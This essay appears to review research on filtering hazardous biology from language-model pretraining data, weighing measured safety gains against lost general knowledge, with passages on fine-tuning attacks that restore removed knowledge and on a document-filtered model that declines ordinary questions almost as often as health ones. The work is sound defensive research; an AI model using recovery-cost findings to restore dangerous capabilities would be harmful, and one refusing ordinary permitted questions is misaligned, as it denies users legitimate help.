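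Suppose the margin is 2 points, the measured drop is 1 point, and the models disagree on 30% of questions. With 450 questions, the interval runs from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 4. The drop is not significant, but the interval includes a loss three times the margin. With 20,000 questions, the interval runs from a loss of 1.8 points to a loss of 0.2, so the drop is significant but small enough to accept. *NOLLI* (2026) provides real examples. It compared models on the same puzzles in English and Korean, and four models showed detectable differences between the languages, all well inside a margin of 10 points.

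The number of questions needed for such a test is roughly

6.2 × (share of questions on which only one model is right) / margin²

with the margin written as a fraction. Singh's 14% and a margin of 2 points give about 2,160 questions. A filtered model that had truly lost nothing would then pass a non-inferiority test 80% of the time. (Singh gives 80% for the two-sided test, but the same arithmetic puts that nearer 60%.) A margin of 1 point needs four times as many questions. At a disagreement rate of 30%, the 2-point margin needs about 4,600 questions, ten times what the biology subset has. With 450 questions, the smallest margin a developer could realistically hope to meet is more than 6 points.

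The developer has to fix the margin before seeing the results because the conclusion can depend on it. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, five of ten pairs of models counted as equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in loss, and all ten did at 0.03. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) shows that a team with no margin can still report the smallest effect its data rule out and avoid calling the result equivalence. This would be easy to add to the filtering experiments because it needs no new training.

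Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance. He also collected 145 comparisons in which the two models had identical accuracy, and in 128 of them the models answered different questions correctly. Filtering could easily have a similar effect. A model might get ten more questions wrong on viral genetics and ten more right on plant anatomy, leaving its biology score unchanged. Publishing each model's answer to every question would let specialists look for such patterns. They would also need answers from two unfiltered runs for comparison, because separately trained models differ on some questions even without filtering.

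### Shortcuts in multiple-choice tests

Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, and three language models that saw only the options all answered the same 405 questions correctly. One of these models had a reported knowledge cutoff before WMDP's release, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

O'Brien and colleagues call these 405 questions "shortcut" and the other 868 "robust". They report accuracy on both groups for the unfiltered model and their two main filtered models.

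| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Term list throughout | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Term list, then two-stage filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The term list seems to remove more knowledge than the other filter across all questions, but slightly less across only the robust ones. Neither ranking is reliable, because the differences between the two filtered models are mostly within sampling error. Still, the change in ranking shows how a team could choose the wrong filter by relying on the original test.

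Removing biology from the training data lowered accuracy on the shortcut questions (middle column) by 17 to 24 points, much more than on the robust questions. Accuracy should barely have changed if models answered the shortcut questions purely from cues such as length. A likely explanation is that a model that knows some biology can often pick out the only true statement among four without seeing the question. The 405 shortcut questions therefore probably measure both real knowledge and test-taking tricks, and discarding them removes some of both from the measurement.

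A cloze test shows the model the question with one answer at a time, so the model can't compare options or rule any out. The program calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusts for the answer's length, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "both A and C" as an option, which left 1,076.

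The measured loss depends on the question format. On the robust multiple-choice questions, the relative score after filtering with the term list was a little over one half. On the cloze version, accuracy fell from 36% to 24%, which is about chance, so the relative score was roughly zero. The cloze result may be closer to what the model can produce unaided. But the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance, so the test can't distinguish a model with no knowledge from one with a little.

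The team also checked whether filtered models did badly because they had seen fewer exam-style questions. They fine-tuned an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after removing any that the term list flagged. Both gained about two points on the robust questions, so the gap remained. The same fine-tuning raised the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score by almost ten points, which is another reason to give little weight to small changes on that test.

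Retain tests may well have the same flaw. MMLU questions also have four options, and O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models beat chance on multiple-choice questions when shown only the options. Yet they removed the shortcut questions only from the hazard test. Suppose an unfiltered model scores 60% on a biology test and a filtered one scores 55%. With chance (25%) as the baseline, the filtered model's relative score is 0.86. If a model with no knowledge of biology could reach 40% through shortcuts, the baseline should be 40%, which lowers the relative score to 0.75.

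Shortcuts therefore tend to make losses look smaller on both kinds of test. Correcting only the hazard test reveals more of the gain in safety but leaves part of the loss in utility hidden. A team could easily correct the MMLU biology test too by giving its options to the same three models and discarding the questions they all answer correctly, though this would make an already small test even smaller. Another option is cloze scoring, which Rathi and Radford also used on their retain questions. Their filtered models generally matched the unfiltered one on those questions under cloze scoring.

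### What recall tests leave out

WMDP and most of the biology in MMLU test whether a model can recognise a fact. Scientists also ask models to explain a surprising result, choose a control for an experiment or work out why a procedure failed. Legitimate laboratory work also depends on practical skill and tool use. WMDP-Bio covers neither, and none of the three teams included a retain test for them.

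Small losses of recall could add up in longer tasks. If a task requires five facts and the model has a 90% chance of recalling each, it recalls all five 59% of the time. If filtering lowers the chance for each fact to 85%, the model recalls all five 44% of the time, so a loss of 5 points per fact becomes a loss of 15 points on the task. This assumes that recalling one fact is independent of recalling another and that the model can't notice and correct an error. A model that can look things up might lose much less, because filtering barely affects its use of documents in the prompt.

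Written answers sometimes give different results from exams. Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, whether the filter had removed documents or tokens. But when the same models wrote answers to consumers' health questions, Claude Sonnet 4 judged the document-filtered model's answers to be noticeably better than the token-filtered model's. For the retain domain, Rathi and Radford used general instructions with the medical ones removed. This test shows that the models could still write sensible answers, but not whether they could still explain biology.

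More demanding tests would not help much with models this small, because filtering can't damage an ability that the unfiltered model never had. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller models were too weak for even the multiple-choice tests to show an effect. O'Brien and colleagues stopped once their unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, and they acknowledge that it is less capable than other open models of its size. A paired test of experimental planning would need two models both large enough to plan experiments, so the two training runs would be much more expensive.

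## What language models lost when trained on filtered text

O'Brien and colleagues trained five models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens each. One learned from unfiltered text. For the other four, they filtered the text in both pretraining and annealing. In each phase they used either the term list alone or the two-stage filter, in which a classifier rechecks the documents the list flags, and they trained one model for each combination. The pretraining runs took place under a computing contract worth $476,000.

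| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP-Bio, robust | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average of last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 76.44% | 47.08% | 55.75% | 56.05% |
| Term list | Term list | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 75.73% | 47.29% | 55.90% | 55.53% |
| Term list | Two-stage | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 76.88% | 54.05% | 55.78% | 57.88% |
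| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 78.35% | 51.81% | 55.41% | 57.37% |
| Two-stage | Term list | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 77.20% | 48.86% | 55.67% | 56.22% |

PIQA tests common sense about physical objects, and HellaSwag asks which continuation of an everyday scene is plausible.

The paper's main text calls using the term list first and the two-stage filter later the "weak filter". This name is a little misleading, and "mixed filter" is a better description, because the team used the stricter filter in pretraining, which supplied ten of every eleven tokens.

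The relative score, which compares accuracy above chance with and without filtering, makes the gains and losses easier to compare.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP-Bio, robust | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term list | Term list | 0.58 | about 0 | 0.91 |
| Term list | Two-stage | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.995 |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| Two-stage | Term list | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

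Every filter removed a large share of the hazardous knowledge, but we can't tell from the hazard tests which removed the most. The four filtered models are within 2.8 percentage points of each other on the robust questions and 2.3 points on the cloze questions. Each test has about a thousand questions, so gaps of that size could easily be due to chance.

MMLU has roughly 14,000 test questions, so it can detect smaller differences. Based on these results, a developer would do better to choose among the four filters by how much general knowledge the model loses with each.

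### The loss of general knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues report "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities". This is hard to reconcile with the MMLU score of the model trained throughout on data filtered by the term list, which was 1.7 points lower than the unfiltered model's. The difference is about 240 questions, or 9% of the unfiltered model's accuracy above chance. Even without comparing the models question by question, the drop is nearly three standard errors, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. In an appendix, the researchers do acknowledge that filtering with the list alone lowers the average score on general tests by less than one point.

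The average score across the four benchmarks makes the loss look small. It fell by only half a point because PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag barely changed. Those three test whether a model can follow a story or an ordinary situation, and a model is unlikely to need virology papers for that. MMLU is the only one of the four that tests academic knowledge, and it counts for a quarter of the average.

The average also hides the loss because it includes gains on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage. It is difficult to see why removing biology would improve that ability. Without LAMBADA, the mixed filter's lead in the average almost disappears, and the loss from using the list throughout grows from 0.5 points to 0.8.

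The mixed filter seems to have barely lowered performance on MMLU, where the filtered model scored only 0.1 points below the unfiltered one. However, the paper reports the same tests again in a table about practice with exam questions, where the gap is 1.0 point. Using that gap would lower the relative score from 0.995 to 0.95.

The filtered model's scores differ between the two tables by no more than about 0.2 points on any general test, while the unfiltered model's scores differ by 0.8 points on MMLU and by much more on LAMBADA. A change in the test settings would probably have changed both models' scores, so the team may have used two different versions of the unfiltered model. If so, the difference between those versions is as large as some of the effects the experiment was meant to measure.

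The mixed filter probably lowered the above-chance MMLU score by between 0% and about 5%, and using the term list throughout probably lowered it by about 9%. Neither estimate accounts for chance differences between training runs. The models are public, so anyone with a few processors could rerun the tests and at least settle the disagreement between the tables.

The comparison also omits the filter that might have reduced the model's usefulness least. The team trained and released a model using data filtered with the classifier's threshold at 0.5, which removed far fewer documents, but the table does not include its scores. If this model lost nearly as much hazardous knowledge as the others, most of the text their filters removed was probably harmless and could have been kept.

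### The annealing stage

Comparing the four filtered models helps separate the effects of filtering at each stage of training. Two of them had annealing data filtered with the term list, and both scored about 43.2% on MMLU even though their pretraining filters differed. The two-stage filter keeps millions of pretraining documents that the term list discards, but keeping them does not seem to have helped.

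Changing the annealing filter made more difference. Switching it from the list to the two-stage filter raised MMLU by 1.6 points when the pretraining data had been filtered with the list, and by 0.8 points when it had been filtered with the two-stage filter. The simplest explanation is that the annealing data was much richer in science than the ordinary web pages used in pretraining. An imprecise filter therefore removes more useful science per document in annealing, and the model has little training left to make up for the loss.

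This suggests that developers should focus on filtering the annealing data precisely. Running the classifier over that data also took about a ninth of the compute needed for the pretraining data.

The evidence for this is thin, though. The team trained each combination only once, and the higher scores could come from the approved biology it added to the annealing data for the mixed filter. The team also used more science in annealing than the recipe it was following, so that the unfiltered model would score well on WMDP-Bio. A developer who uses less science in annealing might see less effect from filtering that stage.

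Readers can easily check when the loss occurs because O'Brien and colleagues released copies of the models saved at the end of pretraining, before annealing began. If the filtered and unfiltered copies have similar MMLU scores, the loss comes from annealing.

### Biology scores

In the version published at a machine learning conference in 2026, O'Brien and colleagues plot scores on MMLU's questions about ordinary biology as bars beside the other general tests, and they describe the effects of filtering on general capabilities as minor. Their statement that there is "no apparent net degradation" applies only to capabilities outside biology.

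Some of the 1.7-point drop in the overall MMLU score under the term list probably came from subjects that the team classes as unrelated to biology. If the four biology subjects accounted for the whole drop, and every subject had equal weight, their scores would have to fall by about 24 points on average. A model that began at 50% would then fall to roughly the score expected from guessing, which seems too extreme.

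Medicine is the obvious place to look for losses. MMLU tests anatomy, clinical knowledge, nutrition, college medicine and professional medicine separately, and the team puts all five in its "no biology" group. Several entries on the term list are medical, so the filter would certainly discard some medical text. Doctors using the model may therefore have lost more than the word "unrelated" suggests. Scores for each of the 57 subjects would show whether they did.

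The overall score is less informative about the mixed filter, because even a large fall in four subjects barely changes it. The two reported drops are 0.1 and 1.0 points, each with a margin of error of about one point. These figures make a collapse in biology unlikely, but a loss of 5 or 10 points in the four subjects would be very hard to detect.

### Alternatives to filtering, and further training

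O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining, to the unfiltered model. It affected scores on the general tests about as little as filtering did. It lowered scores on the multiple-choice hazard questions slightly more than filtering did, and scores on the cloze questions slightly less. A developer worried only about ordinary prompts therefore has a good reason to prefer circuit breaking, which doesn't require training a new model from scratch.

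Circuit breaking made models worse at using hazardous biology supplied in the prompt, so a legitimate user, such as a virologist who pastes in a paper, would be worse off with a circuit-broken model than with a filtered one.

The team tried to strengthen the effect of filtering by adding false information to the training data. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two versions of the papers on the forget domain, one with plausible errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one that replaced the hazardous content with scrambled school-level cell biology. They mixed these documents into the annealing data and found no compelling evidence of an improvement over filtering alone. Further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazard tests. The team suspects that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the questions.

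That failure may benefit users, because a model that lacks a fact may express doubt if a developer trains it to. If the model has instead learned a false fact, its answer will probably sound confident, and a researcher would find the error harder to catch.

The filtered models had still not caught up after 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, of further training on the forget domain. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that this training would cost under $100 for someone who already has suitable data, but it treats that amount of training as enough for full recovery.

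### Anthropic's range of thresholds

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic studied the trade-off by varying the threshold of one classifier. They plotted the relative score on hazardous questions against the relative score on each harmless test, with a point for every threshold. A developer can use such a curve to choose how much hazardous knowledge to remove and see how the harmless scores change.

Aggressive filtering did the most harm to ordinary chemistry and biology, which the team calls natural science, so they used performance on these subjects to choose among their filters. With the chosen filter, they judge that performance on prose, code, natural science and MMLU as a whole was not noticeably worse across the thresholds they plotted. Their main result comes from one of these thresholds, where the hazard score's margin above chance fell by a third with no significant drop elsewhere.

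The natural science result is the one that matters here, but the test was probably too small to support much confidence in it. MMLU's high school and college biology and chemistry sections contain about 750 questions. If the test used those sections, and exactly one of the two models was right on 30% of the questions, the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 5.6 points and would often have missed a smaller one.

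The team doesn't give the unfiltered model's accuracy on natural science. A 5.6-point drop would be 28% of the accuracy above chance if the model scored 45%, and 37% if it scored 40%. The test could therefore have missed a loss of useful science about as large, in relative terms, as the loss of hazardous knowledge that the team counts as a success. Nothing suggests that the loss of useful science was that large.

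The team apparently chose which threshold to highlight after seeing how each model did on the same tests, which favours whichever model scored well by chance. Suppose filtering at each of six thresholds lowers the natural science score by 2 points, and each measurement has an independent random error of 2 points. On average, the best-scoring of the six models would appear half a point better than one trained without filtering. Training a new pair of models at the chosen threshold, with a new random seed, would remove this bias.

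The mathematics scores give a rough idea of how large the random errors are. Filtering lowered the score at some thresholds and raised it at others. Text about weapons has little to do with solving equations, so these changes are probably noise from training and testing. The team says that mathematics was noisier than the other tests, so we can't assume the same error for natural science. Still, the noise in mathematics is a reason not to read much into small changes along any of the curves.

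Both teams found that filtering removed a much larger share of hazardous knowledge than of general knowledge. They used different classifiers and data, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. The size of the effect is less certain. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic describe their model only as medium-sized. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance on the robust questions, about twice the Anthropic model's margin on its own hazard test, so the filter had more knowledge to remove and its effect was easier to measure.

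### Negative results from OpenAI

Some researchers have contrasted these findings with negative results from OpenAI. This contrast is hard to weigh because OpenAI, like some other companies, has published few details of its filtering. O'Brien and colleagues cite a safety report by Wallace and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, which describes extensive attempts to restore hazardous abilities to the company's open-weight model through further training. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the report doesn't give the number of examples or training steps used.

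Attacks on a finished model can show how dangerous it might become, but they show what filtering contributed only if the developer also trained an unfiltered version and attacked it in the same way. Without that comparison, the claim that filtering didn't work is closer to expert opinion than to an experimental result.

If filtering failed, the reason also matters. The filter may have been too narrow, in which case a developer would have to remove more ordinary biology and lose more useful knowledge. The model may instead have inferred the missing facts from the remaining text, and then even a much broader filter might achieve little. Or the filter may have worked until further training restored the knowledge, which would make the result much more relevant to open-weight models than to closed ones. The positive results from the other two teams don't rule out any of these explanations, because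 neither team tested a frontier model.

### From small models to frontier models

The models in these experiments know little biology by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues compared their unfiltered model with six open models of similar size or smaller:

| Model | WMDP-Bio, all questions | WMDP-Bio, robust | WMDP-Bio, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, unfiltered | 52.79% | 43.20% | 36.34% |
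| Gemma 3 4B | 61.04% | 52.42% | 36.15% |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 63.86% | 53.69% | 38.10% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.32% | 58.29% | 42.94% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 66.38% | 56.45% | 45.35% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 69.60% | 61.41% | 49.81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 64.63% | 46.28% |

On the robust questions, the unfiltered model's accuracy exceeds chance by less than half as much as Llama's does. The team attributes the gap mainly to the unfiltered model having been trained on far less text. Frontier models are even larger, and many reason at length before they answer.

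There is some evidence that filtering has more effect on larger models. The protein study cites two 2026 language model projects in which the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the forget domain grew with model size. Rathi and Radford tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues tested models from 50 million to 5 billion. This makes sense, since a larger model learns more from the hazardous documents and so loses more when they are removed.

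The trend is encouraging for safety, but it isn't direct evidence about how much useful knowledge is lost. A larger model would also have learned more from the harmless documents that the filter removes by mistake, so legitimate users might lose more too. A 5% loss of general knowledge in a 7-billion-parameter model could be smaller or larger in a frontier model, and neither of the 2025 experiments tested this by varying model size. O'Brien and colleagues name this as a question for future work.

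A filter with the same recall leaves more hazardous documents in a larger corpus. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is 30 times the size of the one O'Brien and colleagues used for pretraining. If hazardous documents are equally common in both, and a filter catches 98% of them, as the term list did on its test set, the 2% it misses in the larger corpus would equal 60% of all the hazardous documents in the smaller one before filtering. Many would repeat the same facts, so this overstates how much a model could learn from them. Even so, a frontier developer probably needs better recall than a small research project does, and with the same classifier that means discarding more harmless science.

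The most serious reason to doubt that the results carry over is that neither experiment gave models much chance to reason. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to follow instructions, and they scored multiple-choice answers without asking the models to show their working. A stronger model might derive the missing knowledge from related facts.

A model can work out some of the facts that filtering removes, but not others. A model that has read immunology textbooks could probably work out why a vaccine gives poor protection to someone taking drugs that suppress the immune system, even if the filter had removed every paper on the subject. It could not work out how many patients in a particular trial developed antibodies, because someone had to measure that. It would need the paper or another document that reports the result.

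Better reasoning should reduce the loss to legitimate users but also weaken the protection. It is unclear which effect would be larger. Harmless biology may be easier to reconstruct, because a filter leaves most of the surrounding textbooks and papers in the corpus. Hazardous knowledge may depend more on particular measurements and practical experience that reasoning can't supply. If both are true, filtering would look better on stronger models than it does now. But a model that can reason well enough to plan experiments might also not need many of the removed facts, which a test of recalled facts would not detect.

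There is little evidence from deployed frontier models. O'Brien and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's report on its testing and safeguards, among the documents that mention filtering harmful text from pretraining data. Anthropic nevertheless introduced stricter safeguards for Opus 4 in 2025 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This suggests that a developer shouldn't expect filtering alone to rule out this risk in a model this capable, at least if the filter is narrow enough to leave most of biology intact. The filter may still have reduced the risk, since an unfiltered version might have been more capable.

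A filter can lower specialised knowledge much more than general knowledge, and this is the finding most likely to hold for larger models. The small measured loss of usefulness is much less likely to hold, because the models tested would have had little knowledge of advanced biology even without filtering, and the tests could have missed a moderate loss.

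## Removing tokens or parameters instead of whole documents

A document filter can only keep or discard a whole document. Suppose a textbook chapter of 10,000 tokens contains one hazardous paragraph of 300. Discarding the chapter also removes 9,700 harmless tokens, many of them about subjects close to the hazard, while keeping it means the model trains on the hazardous paragraph. A more accurate classifier doesn't solve this, because even when it correctly flags the chapter, the filter must still keep or discard all of it.

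Such mixed documents are common, at least in medicine, the subject that Rathi and Radford filtered in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. In their corpus of educational web pages, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical. If the flagged documents are of average length, removing them also removes non-medical text amounting to about 9% of the corpus.

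Many documents that pass the filter still contain a few medical sentences, and a model can learn from these fragments. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that learned basic French from occasional phrases in English documents.

### How to label a token

Billions of tokens are too many to label by hand, so Rathi and Radford used an existing sparse autoencoder for Google's language model Gemma 2 9B. It breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable subject. One Claude model described each feature, and another judged whether the description was medical. After Rathi and Radford dropped features with unreliable descriptions, about 600 medical features remained.

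A token counts as medical if at least two of these features respond to it at four standard deviations above their average. The label then spreads to any neighboring token that at least one of the 600 features responds to, and the program repeats this step until nothing changes. This is meant to label all three words in "insert the catheter", not only the last.

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over a whole corpus would take too much compute, so the pair trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens labelled this way. The classifier combines two small language models, one that processes text forwards and one that processes it backwards, because the words that show whether "virus" is a medical or a computing term may come after it.

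The document classifier had a higher F1 score on web pages than the token classifier (0.94 against 0.89), but it was the worse filter. Its score measures how accurately it classifies whole documents, and removing a correctly flagged document also removes any harmless text in it.

For a real hazardous field, a developer might not find an autoencoder with suitable features. Rathi and Radford therefore also tried cruder labels, giving each token the label Claude had given its whole sentence or document. Classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse as filters, though the gap grew somewhat in larger models.

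### Hiding a token or deleting it

Once the classifier has marked the tokens, the developer can either mask their loss or remove them. Loss masking leaves the tokens in the text but excludes them from the training loss, so the model reads them as context but is never trained to predict them. Removal replaces each token with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees the original token, and it isn't trained to predict the placeholder either.

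Masking keeps sentences intact, which should help the model learn the harmless words around the masked ones. But the model can still learn from the masked words. If a page discusses the price of a vaccine, the model can use the vaccine's masked name to predict the price, and so forms some idea of what the name refers to. Removing the words prevents this but leaves gaps in harmless sentences.

### What token filtering costs in biology

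Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The forget domain was clinical medicine, human physiology, immunology, virology and medical genetics. The rest of biology was the part of the retain domain closest to the forget domain.

On medical papers, removing tokens caused a compute slowdown of over 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents. This gap may exaggerate how much more precise token removal is. Each classifier used the threshold that maximized its own F1 score, so the token filter may simply have been stricter.

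A second experiment deals with that problem. The two researchers trained models with 521 million parameters on data from which each filter had removed between 3% and 50% of the tokens, then compared models that were equally bad at predicting medical text. The token-filtered models were consistently better at predicting biology papers than the document-filtered ones. This is the best evidence that removing tokens instead of whole documents does less harm to a model's knowledge of neighbouring science.

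Rathi and Radford plot the remaining loss in biology but give no multiple to compare with the 7,000. On multiple-choice questions, their largest token-filtered models did slightly worse than the unfiltered one in biology, and no worse in other sciences or the humanities. They matched the document-filtered model on all the retain tests. Token filtering therefore removed much more medical knowledge than document filtering did, for a similar loss in biology, though the biology test was small.

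Claude rated the token-filtered models' answers to consumers' health questions correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. When asked how doctors treat a clot in an artery, the model trained with masking described the clot as an infection of the heart and liver. The answer was grammatical, so a reader without medical training might not have noticed the error.

Token filtering keeps the 9,700 harmless tokens in the textbook chapter, but it doesn't help a virologist who needs the other 300. How much it would help in virology depends on how often useful and hazardous statements appear in separate sentences, which the experiment with medicine can't show.

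### Refusals and recovery

Token and document filtering also affected refusals differently. Rathi and Radford trained chat versions of their largest models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with tokens deleted declined health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining other questions notably more often. The document-filtered model declined ordinary questions almost as often as health questions, a serious loss of usefulness that a multiple-choice test would not detect.

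The pair suggest that a token-filtered model learns to refuse by distinguishing words it was trained on from words it wasn't. This cue is crude, and the models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to make them refuse questions about one field but answer questions about the other.

Deleted knowledge was also harder to restore. To catch up with the unfiltered model at 1.8 billion parameters, the model with deleted tokens needed 13 times as much medical text as one that had undergone unlearning. Masking required 3 times as much, and document filtering 1.5 times.

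Filtering was also roughly ten times less effective when it started only after 40% of training. A developer who filters just the last part of the corpus to save money would therefore lose most of the benefit.

### What label errors do

The best token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random to see how much errors matter. Flipping 5% of them raised the disagreement from 11% to about 15%, and in that range small increases in error made the filter much less effective. Further errors mattered less once the labels were poor.

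Real classifier errors are unlikely to be random, and systematic errors could be worse. A classifier that misses one medical sentence in ten at random still leaves the model with only scattered pieces of each subject, whereas one that misses the whole literature on a disease lets the model learn that disease properly. Conversely, a classifier that always confuses plant viruses with human ones would remove a small harmless field, and the average biology score would hardly change.

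### Why the effect grows with scale

The tendency of filtering to have more effect on larger models can be put in a formula. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, loss falls roughly as a power of compute, and on medical text it falls more slowly for filtered models. Write C for compute, α for the rate at which the unfiltered models improve and β for the smaller rate of the filtered ones:

unfiltered loss = a × C^(−α)

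filtered loss = b × C^(−β)

Setting the two losses equal and solving for the compute that an unfiltered model would need gives

slowdown = constant × C^(1 − β/α)

Because β is smaller than α, the exponent is positive and the slowdown grows with compute. If β were half of α, the slowdown would grow with the square root of compute. The largest model in the experiment used almost 900 times as much compute as the smallest, so its slowdown would be about 30 times as large.

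Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, offer a plausible explanation for this trend. A small model that trains on virology papers mostly learns general features of language that it could have learned from any other text, so it loses little when a filter removes the papers. A larger model already knows those features and learns more of what is specific to virology. Roland and colleagues call this explanation speculative, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* also attributes the widening gap to unfiltered models improving faster.

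Filters may miss more hazardous documents in a larger corpus, but the gap still widened with model size in Rathi and Radford's experiments. They increased the training text in proportion to model size and used the same classifier throughout, so their largest models trained on about 30 times as many missed medical tokens as their smallest. They warn that the trend could still reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get through.

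The effect on useful knowledge as models grow is less clear. Roland and colleagues found that the loss on retained subjects stayed small up to 5 billion parameters. But they sorted documents by source, such as a biomedical archive for virology, and assumed that every label was correct, so their filter had few harmless documents to remove by mistake. The result suggests that accurate filtering still sacrifices little useful knowledge as models grow. It is much weaker evidence about filters like the term list of O'Brien and colleagues, which mostly removed documents by mistake.

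### Storing hazardous knowledge where it can be deleted

Knowledge localisation trains a model on hazardous text that filtering would remove, but directs what the model learns from that text into a small set of parameters, which the developer can delete afterwards. A single training run therefore yields versions of the model with and without the hazardous knowledge.

The idea comes from *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024). During training, a gradient indicates how each parameter should change to reduce the model's prediction error. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient calculation by a mask that depends on the training example, and no gradient passes through where the mask is zero. With a suitable mask, a virology paper changes only the parameters set aside for virology.

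Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed where the mask applies. The original version blocks signals as they pass backwards through the network, which also distorts the updates to other parameters. The newer one, selective gradient masking, calculates every update normally and then cancels those that would change the wrong parameters. It treats three kinds of training text differently:

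- **Text labelled as hazardous** changes only the parameters set aside for it.
- **Text labelled as harmless** passes through the model with those parameters switched off, so the model learns to work without them.
- **Unlabelled text** trains the whole model in the ordinary way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

This method's main advantage is how it handles unlabelled text. Once labelled examples have taught the reserved parameters some virology, an unlabelled virology paper tends to change those same parameters, because they already contribute most to predicting its text. Researchers call this absorption. Filtering has no equivalent, so a virology paper that the filter misses trains the whole model.

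### Tests of selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues first measured absorption by removing Spanish from small bilingual models trained on children's stories. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the parameters meant to hold Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model. Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

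With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the method removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter, but the model's English was noticeably worse, at the level a filtered model reached 80% of the way through training. The original form of gradient routing was worse at both removing Spanish and preserving English at every level of labelling error tested, although Cloud and colleagues had already shown that it can work when developers find only half of the harmful examples.

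In a second experiment, closer to the real problem, the team trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They compared their method with two document filters. The weak filter removed articles classified as biology, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

The method removed more biology than either filter. On general subjects such as history and culture, it lowered performance as much as wasting 5% or 6% of the training compute would. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, it did worse than the weak filter and better than the strict one. The models trained on filtered data improved on the general subjects because other articles replaced the biology that was removed.

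The weak filter also provides some of the clearest evidence that removing one subject lowers performance on related ones. It kept every article classified as medicine, chemistry or environment, and the filtered model trained on them for more steps than the unfiltered model did, but it still performed worse on those subjects. False positives can't easily explain this, since the filter and the tests used the same classification. However, the classification gives each article only one subject, even when it belongs to two, so part of the loss may come from removing medical material in articles labelled as biology.

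The method resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with the unfiltered one. A strictly filtered model needed the same amount, a weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and a model that had undergone unlearning needed 13 million. All of these results are based on how well the models predict text. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small for WMDP to give meaningful results.

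### Separate modules for separate subjects

Roland and colleagues' method, GRAM, gives each hazardous subject its own module, a small block of extra parameters in every layer, alongside a core that is always active. Training on a virology paper always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time, in a proportion the developer sets. Raising that proportion makes the full model better at virology but leaves more virology knowledge in the core after the module is removed.

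They report results as a compute ratio, which is the share of the unfiltered model's training needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1 on retained subjects means no damage, and a low ratio on the forget domain means effective removal. These ratios are not comparable with Rathi and Radford's multiples, because the ratios come from points along a single training run, while the multiples come from separate models of different sizes.

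In a test on children's stories, with four story topics as the subjects to isolate, the team compared GRAM with filtering and with an unlearning method:

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering, one model per version | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

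The results for GRAM and filtering are within the margin of error of each other. The ratios for removed topics are high because a story about aliens is much like any other children's story, so a model can predict most of it without having trained on stories about aliens.

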